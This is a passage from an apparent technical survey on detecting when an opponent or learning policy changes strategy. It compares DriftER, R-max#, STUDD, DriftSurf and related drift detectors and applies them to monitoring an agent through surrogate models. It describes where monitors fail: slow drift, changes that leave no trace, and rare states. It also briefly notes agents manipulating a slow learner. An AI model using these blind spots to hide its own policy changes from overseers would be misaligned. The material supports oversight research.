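If a model's normal mismatch rate is 5% and decisions are independent, five errors in a row occur by chance about once in 3.4 million decisions, so n = 5 is a cautious setting. The rule suits opponents that suddenly do something completely different. If a switch makes 90% of the predictions wrong, the alarm comes after 7 decisions on average, compared with 62 if it makes half of them wrong. If the mismatch rate rises only to 20%, the alarm takes about 3,900 decisions on average, while the best possible detector would take roughly 100.

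The model also rests on the assumption that the player knows which features of the game the opponent's strategy depends on. For example, an opponent playing "tit for two tats" defects only after the player defects twice in a row. A model based only on the previous round can't represent this rule, so some moves that follow it look like mistakes.

### DriftER in a simulated energy market

In a repeated game in the 2017 paper, the opponent changes strategy at round 750. The error limit of a player without switch detection stays high afterwards, while DriftER relearns and its error falls. Most of the published numbers come from PowerTAC, a simulation in which brokers buy electricity on a wholesale market and sell it to customers. In *Learning Against Non-Stationary Opponents in Double Auctions*, Hernandez-Leal, Taylor and colleagues compared DriftER in PowerTAC with MDP-CL and TacTex, the champion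 of the 2013 competition.

Each timeslot represents one hour, and the learner submits six bids per timeslot. At first the opponent pays up to 20 for energy, so the learner can outbid it by offering 25. At timeslot 100 the opponent starts paying up to 34, and of the learner's five possible prices (15, 20, 25, 30 and 35), only 35 still wins. The learner's model predicts which bids will succeed. Because each timeslot gives six results instead of one, the error limit can rise or fall by chance even when the model is sound. The alarm therefore requires a rise in only m of the last n timeslots.

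TacTex solves a new MDP in every timeslot, but it estimates each one from all the data since the start. After the opponent switches strategy, the old bids still dominate these estimates, much as old counts do in the leaf of a Hoeffding tree.

The delays and accuracies below are averages over ten games of 250 timeslots. The profits are presumably in thousands of euros, with the opponent's profit in brackets. A "noisy" opponent randomly varies its bids around its price limit.

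| Learner | Delay (timeslots) | Accuracy | Profit, fixed bids | Profit, noisy bids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TacTex | no detection | – | 219 (229) | 198 (198) |
| MDP-CL | 85.0 | 58% | 261 (254) | 260 (306) |
| DriftER | 33.2 | 68% | 253 (229) | 256 (229) |

DriftER detected the switch faster and more consistently than MDP-CL, with a standard deviation in delay of 14 timeslots compared with 55. It also traded about 50% more energy (4.4 against 2.9). Even so, detection and the 25 timeslots of relearning took up 58 of the 150 timeslots after the switch. DiGiovanni (2021) warns that other agents may also try to manipulate a slow learner and "teach" it mistaken beliefs about how they will behave.

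The results on profit are less clear. DriftER earned more than TacTex but slightly less than MDP-CL against both opponents, and the standard deviations, 39 to 75, are far larger than the gap between DriftER and MDP-CL. DriftER's advantage is that it stayed well ahead of both opponents, though the size of that lead is also uncertain. The table implies a lead of about 24,000 euros against fixed bids, but the figure is 80,000 in the text of the same paper and in *Bidding in Non-Stationary Energy Markets* (Hernandez-Leal, Taylor and colleagues, 2015).

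Neither PowerTAC paper counts false alarms. Frequent false alarms should have reduced DriftER's profit against the noisy opponent, because each one leads to 25 timeslots of random bids. The profit hardly changed, but this is only indirect evidence that false alarms were rare. The detection theorem adds little reassurance because it covers the opponent's mistakes but not the model's errors. With this type of model, TacTex's predictions were wrong about a third of the time even when the opponent never switched strategy, and longer learning did not help.

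### A switch that leaves no trace

Some switches produce no prediction errors. Suppose the opponent plays Bully and the player has learned the best response, so both defect in every round and earn 1 point each. The opponent then switches to tit-for-tat. Since the player defected in the previous round, tit-for-tat defects too, and both keep defecting as before. The model's predictions are all correct, and the player goes on earning 1 point per round when cooperation would earn 3. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues call this shadowing.

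The player can uncover the switch by cooperating once:

| Round | Player | If still Bully | If now tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cooperates | defects, player earns 0 | defects, player earns 0 |
| 2 | defects | defects, player earns 1 | cooperates, player earns 4 |

Two rounds of defection would have earned 2 points in either case. The test therefore earns the player 1 point less if the opponent hasn't switched strategy and 2 points more if it has, even before the player starts to cooperate regularly.

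The best interval between tests depends on how often the opponent switches, which the player doesn't know in practice. If the opponent switches once in L rounds and the player tests every k rounds, the player loses about L/k points to testing. The player also takes k/2 rounds on average to notice the switch and loses 2 points in each, or k points in total. The combined loss, L/k + k, is smallest when k is the square root of L. For one switch in 400 rounds, that means testing every 20 rounds and losing about 40 points in total.

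Testing for changes after learning a good response is called drift exploration. In *Identifying and Tracking Switching, Non-Stationary Opponents*, Hernandez-Leal, Taylor and colleagues (2016) measured its value using BPR+, an algorithm that starts with a model of each strategy and updates the probability that the opponent is using it. The opponent switched strategies halfway through each 100-round game. The table shows average points per round.

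| Switch | Perfect player | BPR+ with drift exploration | BPR+ without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bully to tit-for-tat | 2.0 | 1.67 | 0.99 |
| Tit-for-tat to Bully | 2.0 | 1.90 | 1.95 |
| Tit-for-tat to Pavlov | 3.0 | 2.98 | 2.99 |

Without exploration, the player gained nothing from the opponent's switch to tit-for-tat. The reverse switch is immediately obvious because the opponent starts defecting against a cooperating player, and BPR+ identified it within three rounds. The switch from tit-for-tat to Pavlov can't be detected while both players cooperate, but it does no harm because cooperation earns 3 points against either strategy.

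Those three rounds depend on knowing the strategies beforehand. BPR+ took about 60 rounds after the switch to learn Bully the first time, but only about three to recognize it when it returned later in the game. If a policy alternates between a few versions, keeping the old surrogates would help an observer in the same way.

### R-max#: revisiting what has gone unchecked

The simplest form of drift exploration is to make a random move now and then. R-max#, from the 2016 paper on exploration, chooses its tests more systematically. It extends R-max, an algorithm which assumes that any action it has tried fewer than m times in a state earns the highest possible reward. The player therefore favors unfamiliar actions until it has tried them m times. If R-max# hasn't updated its estimate for an action in some state for more than τ rounds, it erases the estimate and assumes the highest reward again,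 so the player goes back to test the action.

R-max# never raises an alarm. It relearns old parts of the model on a schedule, whether or not the opponent has switched.

Its theorem promises close to the best possible reward after a switch, with high probability. For that, τ has to be of the order

(2m |S| |A| T / ε) log( |S| |A| / δ )

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, T is the number of rounds the player plans ahead, ε is the permitted shortfall in reward and δ the permitted risk of failure. The opponent also has to keep each strategy for about twice that long, and the player has to relearn every combination of state and action in time. For the prisoner's dilemma with m = 2, T = 10, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 16,000 rounds. The experiments used values of τ between 5 and 250, so their results don't rest on the theorem. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues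 say themselves that the assumptions may be too strong to describe how the algorithm performs in practice.

In prisoner's dilemma games of 1,000 rounds, in which the opponent switched strategy about ten times, a perfect player averaged 2.33 points per round. MDP-CL averaged 1.84, and adding random exploration raised this to 2.05. R-max# averaged 1.73 because it spent too much time checking for switches. Combining R-max# with MDP-CL gave an average of 2.09, which was not significantly better than MDP-CL with random exploration.

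In a bargaining experiment, R-max#'s earnings depended heavily on τ. A buyer values an item at 10. The seller insists on 8 until round 100, then starts accepting 6 if the buyer holds out. A buyer who keeps offering 8 still has every offer accepted, but earns 2 each time instead of nearly 4. R-max# earned 2.16 on average with τ = 100. With τ = 20 it earned 1.10, less than the 1.79 earned by plain R-max, which never checks again. The best τ matched the time of the switch, which a player normally can't know.

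A learner that loses very little when nothing changes can lose a lot when something does. Lecture notes from the University of Washington cover a theorem that shows this for a learner that repeatedly chooses between two options. Over enough rounds, its total loss when nothing changes, multiplied by its total loss in some case with at most two changes, is at least the number of rounds divided by 22. The learner keeps the first loss small by rarely trying the inferior option, so it notices late when that option becomes the better one. An exploratory move may also provoke the opponent into switching, as Hernandez-Leal and colleagues note.

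### Watching without taking part

An observer who only watches can't test the opponent by cooperating once. If the opponent's partner always defects, the record of moves is the same whether the opponent plays Bully or tit-for-tat, so no amount of data would let any drift detector find a switch between the two.

Guo (2026), in *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring*, analyses a similar problem in poker. A player who folds does not show their cards, so the hands that reach a showdown contain no folds. If an opponent folds strong hands 30% of the time when facing a final bet, an estimate based only on showdowns would put this rate at zero, and more data would shrink the confidence interval around the wrong number. Guo also describes "public twins", opponents who fold equally often overall but with different cards. An observer who sees only the public moves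 cannot tell them apart, yet the best responses to them can differ.

Guo chooses lines of play that bring more hands to a showdown. If an opponent holds a strong hand at some point in 50% of games and calls with it in 35% of games, the remaining 15% must be folds. The method uses only tests that keep the player's worst-case expected result above a set minimum. In simulations with public twins, it found the hidden difference in all 30 runs and gave no false alarms in the control runs. The opponents in Guo's analysis never change during data collection, so the results show that active tests can expose a hidden difference but don't show how fast they would expose a switch.

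The absence of an alarm shows only that the policy still acts as expected in the states it has visited recently. An observer who can't query the policy in other states has to wait for them to occur, which may happen more often in a busy service with many users than in a routine task. Any observer can adapt the record-keeping of R-max# by noting when each leaf of the surrogate last received a decision and marking its rule as unconfirmed if a set time passes without another.

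### Opponents that change slowly

All these methods assume that the opponent keeps one strategy long enough for the player to learn it, then changes completely from one round to the next. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues say they focus on these drastic changes, not on slow, continuous ones. A policy in training rarely stays the same for that long. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses the term "policy drift" for the case where all agents keep updating, so the record of play never comes from one stable set of policies.

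DriftER's rule is poorly suited to slow change. Suppose the mismatch rate starts at 5% and rises by one percentage point every 100 decisions, and the alarm requires five errors in a row. The alarm would typically come after about 2,400 decisions, when the model is wrong 29% of the time. The player would then learn a new model while the opponent was still changing, so the model would be out of date by the end of the learning phase. MDP-CL should cope somewhat better, because its first model stays fixed and small differences from it can add up until they exceed the threshold. But MDP-CL would also have to learn its next model while the opponent was still changing.

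## STUDD: an alarm from disagreement between a model and its imitator

DriftER and MDP-CL compare an opponent's moves with a model of the opponent. STUDD, by Cerqueira and colleagues, similarly compares a classifier with a second model that imitates it, and raises an alarm when the two start to disagree more often. The method suits cases where the true answers come late or never. A bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays a loan, so it can't monitor the error rate of the model that approved the loan, but it can check immediately whether the two models agree.

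The program first trains the classifier, or teacher, on an initial batch of labelled examples, usually 1,000. The teacher then predicts the labels of the same examples, and a second model, the student, learns to reproduce those predictions. When new examples arrive, both models classify them, and a Page-Hinkley test monitors how often they disagree, which requires no true labels. After an alarm, someone has to supply the true labels of the latest 1,000 examples, and the program trains a new teacher and student on them.

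### Results on 19 data streams

Cerqueira and colleagues tested STUDD and nine alternatives on 19 streams, including electricity prices, credit applications and insects flying through a laser beam. The classifier was always a random forest of 100 trees. They measured its accuracy with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky guesses:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

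A perfect classifier has a kappa of 1, and one that does no better than chance has a kappa of 0. Correcting fidelity for chance agreement in the same way would help, because a single-leaf surrogate always has a kappa of 0, however common its one action is.

The table shows average ranks among the ten methods, where lower is better. The labelling cost is the share of the stream for which a method used labels.

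| What triggers retraining | Rank for accuracy | Rank for labelling cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the model never changes) | 7.82 | 2.13 |
| Disagreement with the student (STUDD) | 6.97 | 3.50 |
| Change in the model's outputs, sliding reference | 6.58 | 4.34 |
| Change in the model's outputs, fixed reference | 5.79 | 4.76 |
| Change in any input feature, fixed reference | 4.50 | 8.58 |
| Rise in errors, with all true labels | 4.34 | 6.24 |
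| The end of every batch | 4.16 | 9.24 |

STUDD used fewer resources than every other method that adapts, but its accuracy was closer to that of a model that never changes than to that of a method whose detector has all the labels. The most accurate method had no detector and retrained the model after every batch.

STUDD's clearest success was on AbruptInsects, a stream with an artificial sudden change. It raised its alarm soon after the detector with full labels, and both ended with a kappa of 0.79, against 0.56 for the model that never changed. On Bike, a stream of data on demand for rental bikes, STUDD raised no alarm and its kappa was 0.02, while the detector with full labels raised five alarms and reached 0.31.

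On at least six streams, STUDD used no labels after the initial batch, so it can't have raised an alarm. On four of these, the detector with full labels raised no alarm either. The other two were Bike and the original insect stream, where the detector with full labels retrained twice and was slightly less accurate than STUDD (0.77 against 0.81). Retraining also hurt on a stream from chemical sensors, where STUDD retrained five times and scored 0.32, against 0.38 for the model that never changed.

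Cerqueira and colleagues call STUDD conservative and recommend it where false alarms are a serious problem. But few alarms can also mean many missed drifts. Nobody knows when most of these streams really changed, so the experiment can't show whether STUDD avoided false alarms or missed drifts, and it gives no detection delays or false alarm rates. Their summary is also too favorable in places. It calls STUDD's accuracy on Rialto, a stream of images of buildings, comparable to that of the supervised methods, although the kappas were 0.26 for STUDD and 0.44 with full labels.

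### What two unchanging models can detect

Between alarms, neither the teacher nor the student changes, so only a change in the inputs can make them disagree more often. Suppose people start renting more bikes in the same weather and at the same hours. The right answers change, but both models receive the same kinds of input and give the same answers as before, so they disagree as often as they did. The Page-Hinkley test can't detect such a change at any setting. This kind of change may explain the failure on Bike, though the experiment doesn't establish the cause.

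The student was also a random forest of 100 trees, too large for anyone to read. It was probably close to a duplicate of the teacher. With the software's default settings, a forest reproduces its training labels almost perfectly, so the student learned from nearly the same labels as the teacher. Two such forests disagree mainly near the boundaries between classes and where examples are scarce. A small, readable tree would also disagree with the teacher wherever it was too simple to match the teacher's predictions, so its normal mismatch rate would be higher and small changes would take longer to detect.

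A surrogate for a policy has an advantage over STUDD in that refitting it after an alarm needs no labelling work, because its labels are the policy's own actions. An alarm then mainly takes the time of the person who investigates it. But the policy, which takes the place of the teacher, can also change, so a rise in disagreement could come from a change in the policy as well as in the inputs.

### Replaying a fixed set of inputs

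If the observer can query the policy, the simplest way to tell a change of policy from a change of inputs is to store a set of states and run every new version of the policy on them:

change since version 0 = (number of stored states where version k and version 0 choose different actions) / (number of stored states)

For a deterministic policy, any difference in actions means the policy has changed, but a stochastic policy can choose differently in the same state by chance. If it goes left half the time and right the other half, two runs of the same version will differ in about half of such states. The observer therefore has to compare action probabilities or run each state many times. During training, churn would also set off an alarm triggered by any difference after almost every update, so the observer needs to tolerate some differences or give more weight to the states that matter.

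An observer who also keeps the old version of the policy can measure how much each cause contributes. Suppose the mismatch rate between a frozen surrogate and the live policy has risen from 5% to 14%, and the old version disagrees with the surrogate in 11% of today's states. Six percentage points of the rise then come from the new states and three from the new policy. The three points can understate the change in the policy, because some changes turn a mismatch into a match. If the policy chooses between two actions, for example, the new version might differ from the old one in 8% of today's states, with 5.5% becoming mismatches and 2.5% becoming matches. Comparing the two versions directly would show the full 8%.

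The main weakness of a fixed set is that it can only reveal changes in the states it contains. If a policy changes in a fraction p of states, a random set of N states misses the change entirely with probability

(1 − p)ᴺ

A set of 1,000 states has a 37% chance of missing a change that affects one state in 1,000 and a 90% chance of missing one that affects one in 10,000. To catch the rarer change with 95% probability, the set needs about 30,000 states.

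People can also choose states for the set deliberately instead of at random. If they include a rare but dangerous state, the next replay reveals a change there long before the overall mismatch rate would, but this works only for dangers they have thought of.

A set of stored states also becomes outdated as the agent meets situations that did not exist when the observer collected it. The observer can add recent states at intervals and record the current version's actions in them as a baseline, but should keep the old states so that the long-term comparison continues. If a policy has memory, its choices depend on what came before, so the set has to contain whole sequences of observations. Since the stored states don't change in response to the policy's actions, a replay doesn't show where a changed action would have led.

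### A threshold that moves a little each day

Often the observer can't query the policy and sees only its live decisions. The choice between freezing and updating the surrogate then matters a great deal, especially when the policy changes slowly.

A hypothetical delivery robot brakes when an obstacle is less than 5 metres away. It makes 1,000 decisions a day, with obstacles at distances spread evenly between 0 and 10 metres. As its policy adapts, the braking distance grows by 1 centimetre a day, so each day the action changes in another 0.1% of states. Each surrogate learns a braking distance from the robot's decisions, and also disagrees with the robot in a further 1% of decisions for reasons unrelated to the braking distance.

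One surrogate stays as it was on day 0. Another learns every night from that day's decisions alone, and a third learns from all decisions so far. Their mismatch rates develop as follows:

| Day | Braking distance | Frozen on day 0 | Refitted to the latest day | Fitted to all days so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 m | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 5.10 m | 2.0% | 1.1% | 1.6% |
| 50 | 5.50 m | 6.0% | 1.1% | 3.6% |
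| 100 | 6.00 m | 11.0% | 1.1% | 6.1% |

If v is the share of states that change per day, the pattern for the first two surrogates after t days is

frozen: mismatch = floor + v × t

updated: mismatch = floor + v × lag

The frozen surrogate's mismatch rate measures how far the policy has moved. The updated surrogate's rate measures how fast the policy is moving multiplied by the surrogate's lag, which is one day here. The surrogate fitted to all days lags by about half the elapsed time, because it weights old and new decisions equally.

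A CUSUM detector set for a rise in the disagreement rate from 1% to 3%, with the threshold of 13.8 used earlier, would typically raise an alarm on the frozen surrogate within two weeks. By then the braking distance would have changed by less than 15 centimetres. On the updated surrogate, the disagreement rate rises once, from 1.0% to 1.1%, and stays there. By Lorden's limit, even an ideal detector needs about 280,000 decisions to detect such a small rise at one false alarm per million decisions. That would take 280 days, during which the braking distance would grow by 2.8 metres. If the drift had already begun when the observer measured the normal rate, that rate would be 1.1% and there would be no rise to detect.

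*DriftSurf* (Tahmasbi, Jothimurugesan and colleagues, 2021) describes the same problem. It calls a model that keeps learning after a drift a "moving target", because the model may slowly adapt to the new data and make the drift harder to detect. The DriftSurf algorithm therefore uses frozen snapshots to look for drift. An earlier version of the paper (Tahmasbi, Tirthapura and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from electricity price data. A model that went on learning from all the data made more errors just after the drift, then recovered by itself. Its average error rate was 30.2%, slightly lower than that of every method designed to adapt. That is good for predicting prices, but anyone watching the model's errors for signs of drift would have had only a short time to notice.

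The ranks from STUDD's experiment weakly support fixed references. The two methods that tracked the model's outputs differed only in whether they compared recent outputs with a fixed or a sliding window of earlier ones. The fixed window ranked better for accuracy (5.79 against 6.58) and slightly worse for the amount of labelling required. Cerqueira and colleagues consider both methods' advantage over STUDD negligible on most streams, so the gap between the two is little evidence that a fixed window is better.

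Someone who reads the updated surrogate can see the slow drift. Its rule is "brake below 5 metres" on day 0 and "brake below 6 metres" on day 100. Without querying the policy, the observer could also run the frozen and updated surrogates on the same states and would find that they disagree on 10% of the states. Doing the same with an archive of old surrogates shows roughly when the policy changed.

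### Keeping a pair

*Paired learners for concept drift* (Bach and Maloof, 2008) combines two learners. The stable learner trains on all the data so far and makes the predictions, while the reactive learner trains only on a short, recent window. When nothing is changing, the stable learner should be more accurate because it has more data, so if the reactive learner does better, the data have probably changed.

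*LUNAR* (2020) describes the algorithm using a circular list of W bits, one for each recent example. According to *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020), the algorithm tracks how often the stable learner is wrong where the reactive learner is right. When the share of such examples in the list passes a threshold, the reactive learner replaces the stable one. Mistakes that both learners make don't count, which is useful for surrogates. If the two robot surrogates share the 1% of mismatches unrelated to braking, those mismatches don't affect the alarm.

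With a list of 1,000 decisions and a threshold of 2%, the pair would detect the robot's drift after about 40 days. A frozen surrogate in place of the stable learner would shorten this to about 20, because the stable learner follows half of the drift. After the replacement, the stable learner starts again from the current behavior and the next alarm comes about 40 days later, so slow drift produces a series of separate alarms. Each replacement also removes the old reference, so an observer can tell how far the policy has moved in total only by archiving the replaced surrogates. *Active learning for data streams* (2023) similarly argues that a pair whose reactive learner uses only the newest batch can't handle gradual drift effectively, because each replacement discards what the model learned from earlier data.

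Bach and Maloof tested their method on two artificial problems and three real ones: scheduling meetings, predicting electricity prices and detecting malware. The pair of models did as well as or better than methods that needed more time and memory. These results cover prediction accuracy but not false alarm rates. Tahmasbi and colleagues object that the method has no theoretical guarantee and doesn't control false switches when nothing is changing.

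A batch variant in *Automated Adaptation Strategies for Stream Learning* (2018) illustrates the risk. It adds one to a counter whenever the reactive learner is more accurate on a batch, and replaces the stable learner when the counter exceeds a threshold. The counter resets only after a replacement. If the reactive learner is more accurate on one batch in ten by chance and the threshold is five, the variant makes a false replacement every 60 batches on average.

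For a monitor, the two surrogates work best alongside a fixed set of test states, where the policy can be queried. The combinations usually have these explanations:

| Frozen surrogate's mismatch | Updated surrogate's mismatch | Policy's answers on the fixed set | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Normal | Changed | The policy changed slowly, or some time ago |
| High | High | Changed | The policy changed recently |
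| High | Normal or high | Same | The agent is in unfamiliar states |
| Normal | High | Same | The updated surrogate has learned badly or has too little data |
| Normal | Normal | Changed | The policy changed in states the agent now rarely visits |

Without the fixed set, the first and third rows can look identical. When an agent moves into unfamiliar states, the updated surrogate learns them but not the frozen one, even if the policy hasn't changed. *Concept Drift Learning with Alternating Learners* (2017) also pairs a long-memory model with a short-memory one and distinguishes four outcomes of the comparison. Only one outcome both indicates a change and provides a useful replacement for the long-memory model.

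### DriftSurf: checking an alarm before acting on it

DriftSurf reduces the harm from false alarms by treating the first alarm as tentative. Normally, one model makes the predictions and keeps learning. DriftSurf also keeps a frozen snapshot of that model from each of the two latest time windows, taken when the model was performing best. If the better snapshot's loss on a new batch exceeds its earlier best by more than a threshold δ, DriftSurf starts training a new model from scratch alongside the old one.

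This trial period lasts a set number of batches, four in the 2020 version. If the snapshot's loss returns to normal, the trial ends early. Otherwise the program takes a snapshot of the new model halfway through and tests it against the old snapshot on the remaining batches, which neither has trained on. The new model takes over permanently only if its loss is lower by a margin, set to δ/2 in the experiments. During the trial, the program predicts with whichever model did better on the previous batch, so it doesn't use a bad model for long if the drift is real.

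Tahmasbi and colleagues prove that, when nothing has changed, the probability of starting a trial at any given step is at most

2 exp(−mδ²/8)

where m is the number of examples per batch. With δ = 0.1 and batches of 1,000, as on several of their data sets, this limit is 57%, which is hardly reassuring. With batches of 5,810, as on their CoverType data about forests, it is 0.14%. The second check matters more. The probability that a false suspicion leads to a replacement is at most of order 1/β², where β is the age of the old snapshot's model when the program froze it. A model that has learned for twice as long is therefore about four times less likely to lose its place by mistake, according to this bound.

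If a detector has a 5% risk of a false alarm at each step and restarts the model after every alarm, the model will be only about 20 steps old on average, however long the stream runs. DriftSurf's theory guarantees an average age of more than a quarter of the elapsed time once the stream has run long enough, so over 250 steps after 1,000. The guarantees assume that examples are independent within each stable period, and the guarantees about recovery after a drift also assume that the drift is sudden.

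The experiments used 13 data sets and measured false alarms only through their effect on errors. The table gives average error rates. "Restart at every alarm" uses DriftSurf's detector but no trial period. MDDM is another detector that also restarts the model at every alarm.

| Data set | MDDM | Restart at every alarm | DriftSurf |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEA, no noise | 8.6% | 9.7% | 8.6% |
| SEA, 20% noise | 28.9% | 24.9% | 24.3% |
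| CoverType | 31.1% | 26.7% | 26.8% |
| Electricity | 34.4% | 32.0% | 29.0% |
| Power supply | 32.2% | 30.8% | 29.2% |
| Hyperplane, fast drift | 16.3% | 16.8% | 17.3% |
| Average of all 13 | 23.2% | 22.4% | 21.9% |

MDDM signalled drift continually on CoverType and Electricity, and DriftSurf avoided most of the resulting damage. But the fairest test of the trial period compares DriftSurf with the same detector without it, and the average gain in that comparison is only half a percentage point. The gain was largest on Electricity and power supply, where the detector alone gave many false alarms. The trial period also made DriftSurf less sensitive to the choice of δ, which helps an observer who doesn't know how large a change to expect.

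An observer of a policy could use the same procedure before alerting anyone. When the frozen surrogate's mismatch rate rises, the program fits a new surrogate to the decisions made since, then runs a trial that compares the two on later decisions. If the new one is clearly better, a person receives both trees and can read what differs. A robot that spends a second in an awkward position would not cause an alarm, because the mismatch rate would return to normal before the trial ended. But a lasting move into unfamiliar states would still cause one even if the policy had not changed, because a surrogate fitted to those states would do better there. The check also delays every real alarm until the end of the trial. DriftSurf can switch models for its predictions earlier than that, but an alarm sent earlier would not have passed the check. The 2020 version also logs every suspicion and replacement,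 so people can later judge whether each replacement was justified.

This design has more trouble with continual change. On the Hyperplane data, where the drift never stops, DriftSurf did worse than both detectors that simply restarted, because it can't start another model during a trial. Khan and Sadaoui note that a new pattern must stay stable for some time before a detector can distinguish it from noise. While a policy is training, the candidate surrogate could therefore be out of date before it passes the check.

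## Summaries of what changed in a learning system

When an alarm is genuine, someone has to find out what the policy now does differently. If the surrogate is a small tree, they can compare its old and new rules side by side. This is impractical when the tree has hundreds of leaves or a training run produces thousands of versions of a policy. Some summaries for these cases divide the run into periods and describe how the agent's movements differed between them. Others track how much a model relies on each input feature.

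### Regions and periods

*Summarising and Comparing Agent Dynamics with Contrastive Spatiotemporal Abstraction* (Bewley, Lawry and Richards, 2022) describes an algorithm that works from a record of an agent's movements. Each entry holds a state, the next state, and the version of the policy that was running. The algorithm divides the possible states into box-shaped regions, such as "x below 4 and y above 7", and counts how often each version moved the agent from one region to another. It doesn't use the agent's network or its chosen actions, so an observer could apply it to an agent they can only watch.

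The aim is to have few regions but large differences between the versions' movements. The algorithm measures these differences with the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

JSD = H( Σ ρ_i J_i ) − Σ ρ_i H(J_i)

Here J_i is the distribution of version i's movements between regions, H is entropy, and the weights ρ_i, which sum to 1, set how much each version counts. The first term is the entropy of the versions' mixed movements, and the second is the weighted average of each version's own entropy. The difference is how much information a single movement gives about which version made it. For two equally weighted versions, it ranges from 0 bits if they move in the same way to 1 bit if they have no movements in common.

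Suppose an early version of an agent spends 90% of its steps below a wall and 10% above it, while a late version spends half its steps on each side. Crossings are rare enough to ignore. With a boundary at the wall, the mixture has an entropy of 0.881 bits and the versions have an average entropy of 0.734 bits, so the divergence is 0.147 bits. A boundary that put half of each version's steps on each side would give a divergence of zero.

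The algorithm starts with a single region that covers everything. It tries every candidate boundary along every feature, makes the split that raises the divergence most, and repeats the search. Each split has to raise the divergence by more than a fixed penalty, or the algorithm stops. It then divides time in the same way, starting with one period and adding boundaries between episodes. With m regions and n periods, the whole objective is

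JSD − c_region (m − 1) − c_period (n − 1)

The penalties control the length of the summary. Without them, the algorithm would keep splitting, because a further split never lowers the divergence. Bewley and colleagues set them to 0.05 per region and 0.01 per period, so the boundary at the wall in the example would be worth making.

### A maze and a lunar lander

In the first experiment, an agent learned over 750 episodes to steer a marker around two walls to a goal. The algorithm produced 12 regions and 10 periods. Its first and third splits fell exactly at the two walls, although it had no information about their location. The agent's ability to get past each wall was evidently one of the main things that changed during training.

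The summary also showed temporary habits. During two separate stretches, the agent kept visiting the bottom left corner and failing to find its way out, and in the sixth period it often got stuck below a wall. Someone who compared only the first and last versions would have missed both habits. The boundaries between periods coincided with jumps and turns in the agent's reward, though Bewley and colleagues judged this by eye.

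The second experiment used a lunar lander with eight numbers in its state. The lander acted at random for 250 episodes and then learned for another 250. The algorithm found 12 regions and six periods. At first the lander mostly drifted outwards from the centre. Later it stopped approaching from the left for a while, and eventually it settled into landing on the left side of the pad. The researchers gave each region a label, such as "low and central", and then wrote this account themselves from diagrams of the movements.

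The random episodes served as a check, because a random policy does not change and any boundary within those episodes would have been false. All five boundaries fell in the learning half, before the reward levelled off.

This is encouraging, but it is a single run and tests only for false boundaries, not missed ones. Bewley and colleagues argue that splitting a period without change gains nothing on average. In a finite record the measured gain is usually slightly positive, for the same reason that a worthless test in a Hoeffding tree seems to have some information gain, and picking the best of hundreds of possible boundaries raises it further. The penalty of 0.01 was evidently large enough here, but no theorem connects it to a rate of false boundaries. An observer could set the penalty using a long recording of a policy that hasn't changed, as with a detector's threshold.

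### Small changes and live data

Penalties that keep a summary short can also remove small changes from it. If two equally weighted periods differ in only 10% of steps, the divergence between them is at most about 0.1 bits. The delivery robot whose braking distance grew from 5 to 6 metres is an example, if its movements are otherwise the same. The algorithm would need three splits to isolate the change, at 5 metres, at 6 metres, and between slow and fast movement. With a penalty of 0.05 each, these splits would lower the objective, so the best summary would omit the change.

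Rare changes add even less to the divergence, however dangerous they are. Bewley and colleagues suggest starting the algorithm with regions of interest, such as goals and penalty areas, which would help with known dangers. Short-lived changes can also be missed, because the gain from dividing a period is the period's weight multiplied by the divergence between its two parts, and because the experiments allowed no period shorter than 25 episodes in the maze or 15 in the lander.

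Movements also depend on where the agent starts and on its environment. If the agent started from different positions or someone moved a wall, the summary would show a contrast even if every version of the policy chose the same actions in the same states. The summary may also omit a change in actions that only affects movement within a region. An observer who can query the policy should therefore confirm a contrast by comparing the versions' actions on a fixed set of states.

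The algorithm analyzes a finished run. Every split depends on the whole record, so new episodes could change the regions and periods already found. Bewley and colleagues leave a version for streaming data to future work. For now, an observer could keep the regions from an earlier run and calculate how well a new episode fits each of that run's periods, as Bewley and colleagues do for recorded episodes. One late landing most closely resembled the second period until the craft touched down, which ruled out that period and left the last one as the best match.

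The same calculation could show that an agent had returned to an old strategy. However, a movement with a count of zero in some period rules that period out completely, even if the movement was absent by chance. Adding a small number to every count would prevent this.

The divergence measures how well one could guess the period from a movement. *Model based Explanations of Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues, 2023) proposes a related approach, which is to train a model to capture a drift in the data and then explain that model. *REVEAL-IT* (Ao, Khan and colleagues, 2024) instead draws the agent's own network as a diagram, marks the connections that each training task changed, and trains a second network to pick out the updates that mattered most for success. This can help developers choose training tasks, but a reader can't tell from a changed connection what the agent will do differently.

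### Feature importance for a changing model

One way to measure how much a model relies on a feature is to replace the feature's value with one from another example and see how much worse the model's predictions become. The usual method, permutation feature importance, needs a stored data set and a fixed model. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2022), in *Incremental Permutation Feature Importance (iPFI)*, adapted it to models that learn from a stream. For each new example, their program borrows the feature's value from an earlier example and calculates

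λ_t = loss with the borrowed value − loss with the real value

It then updates the feature's importance score with the same kind of running average as iSAGE, giving the newest value a weight of α, the smoothing rate, and the old score a weight of 1 − α. The score is roughly an average over the last N examples, where α = 2/(N + 1).

If the observer can query a deterministic policy, the observer can use the policy's real action as the correct answer and needs no surrogate. The loss with the feature's real value is then always zero, and the score estimates how often the action changes when the feature has a borrowed value.

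Fumagalli and colleagues prove how accurate the expected score is, averaged over the random choice of earlier examples. If the model never changes, the score falls short of the true importance by a fraction (1 − α)^k after k updates, which soon becomes negligible. With a reservoir of L earlier examples to borrow from, the variance is at most of order α + 1/L. For a changing model, the bias is at most

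δ + δ_S + a term that shrinks like (1 − α)^t

where δ limits how far the outputs of any earlier version differ from those of the current one on real inputs, and δ_S does the same for inputs with borrowed values. After a large change, both limits are large, so the theorem promises little just when a reader most needs the score. The results also assume independent examples, which an agent's successive states are not.

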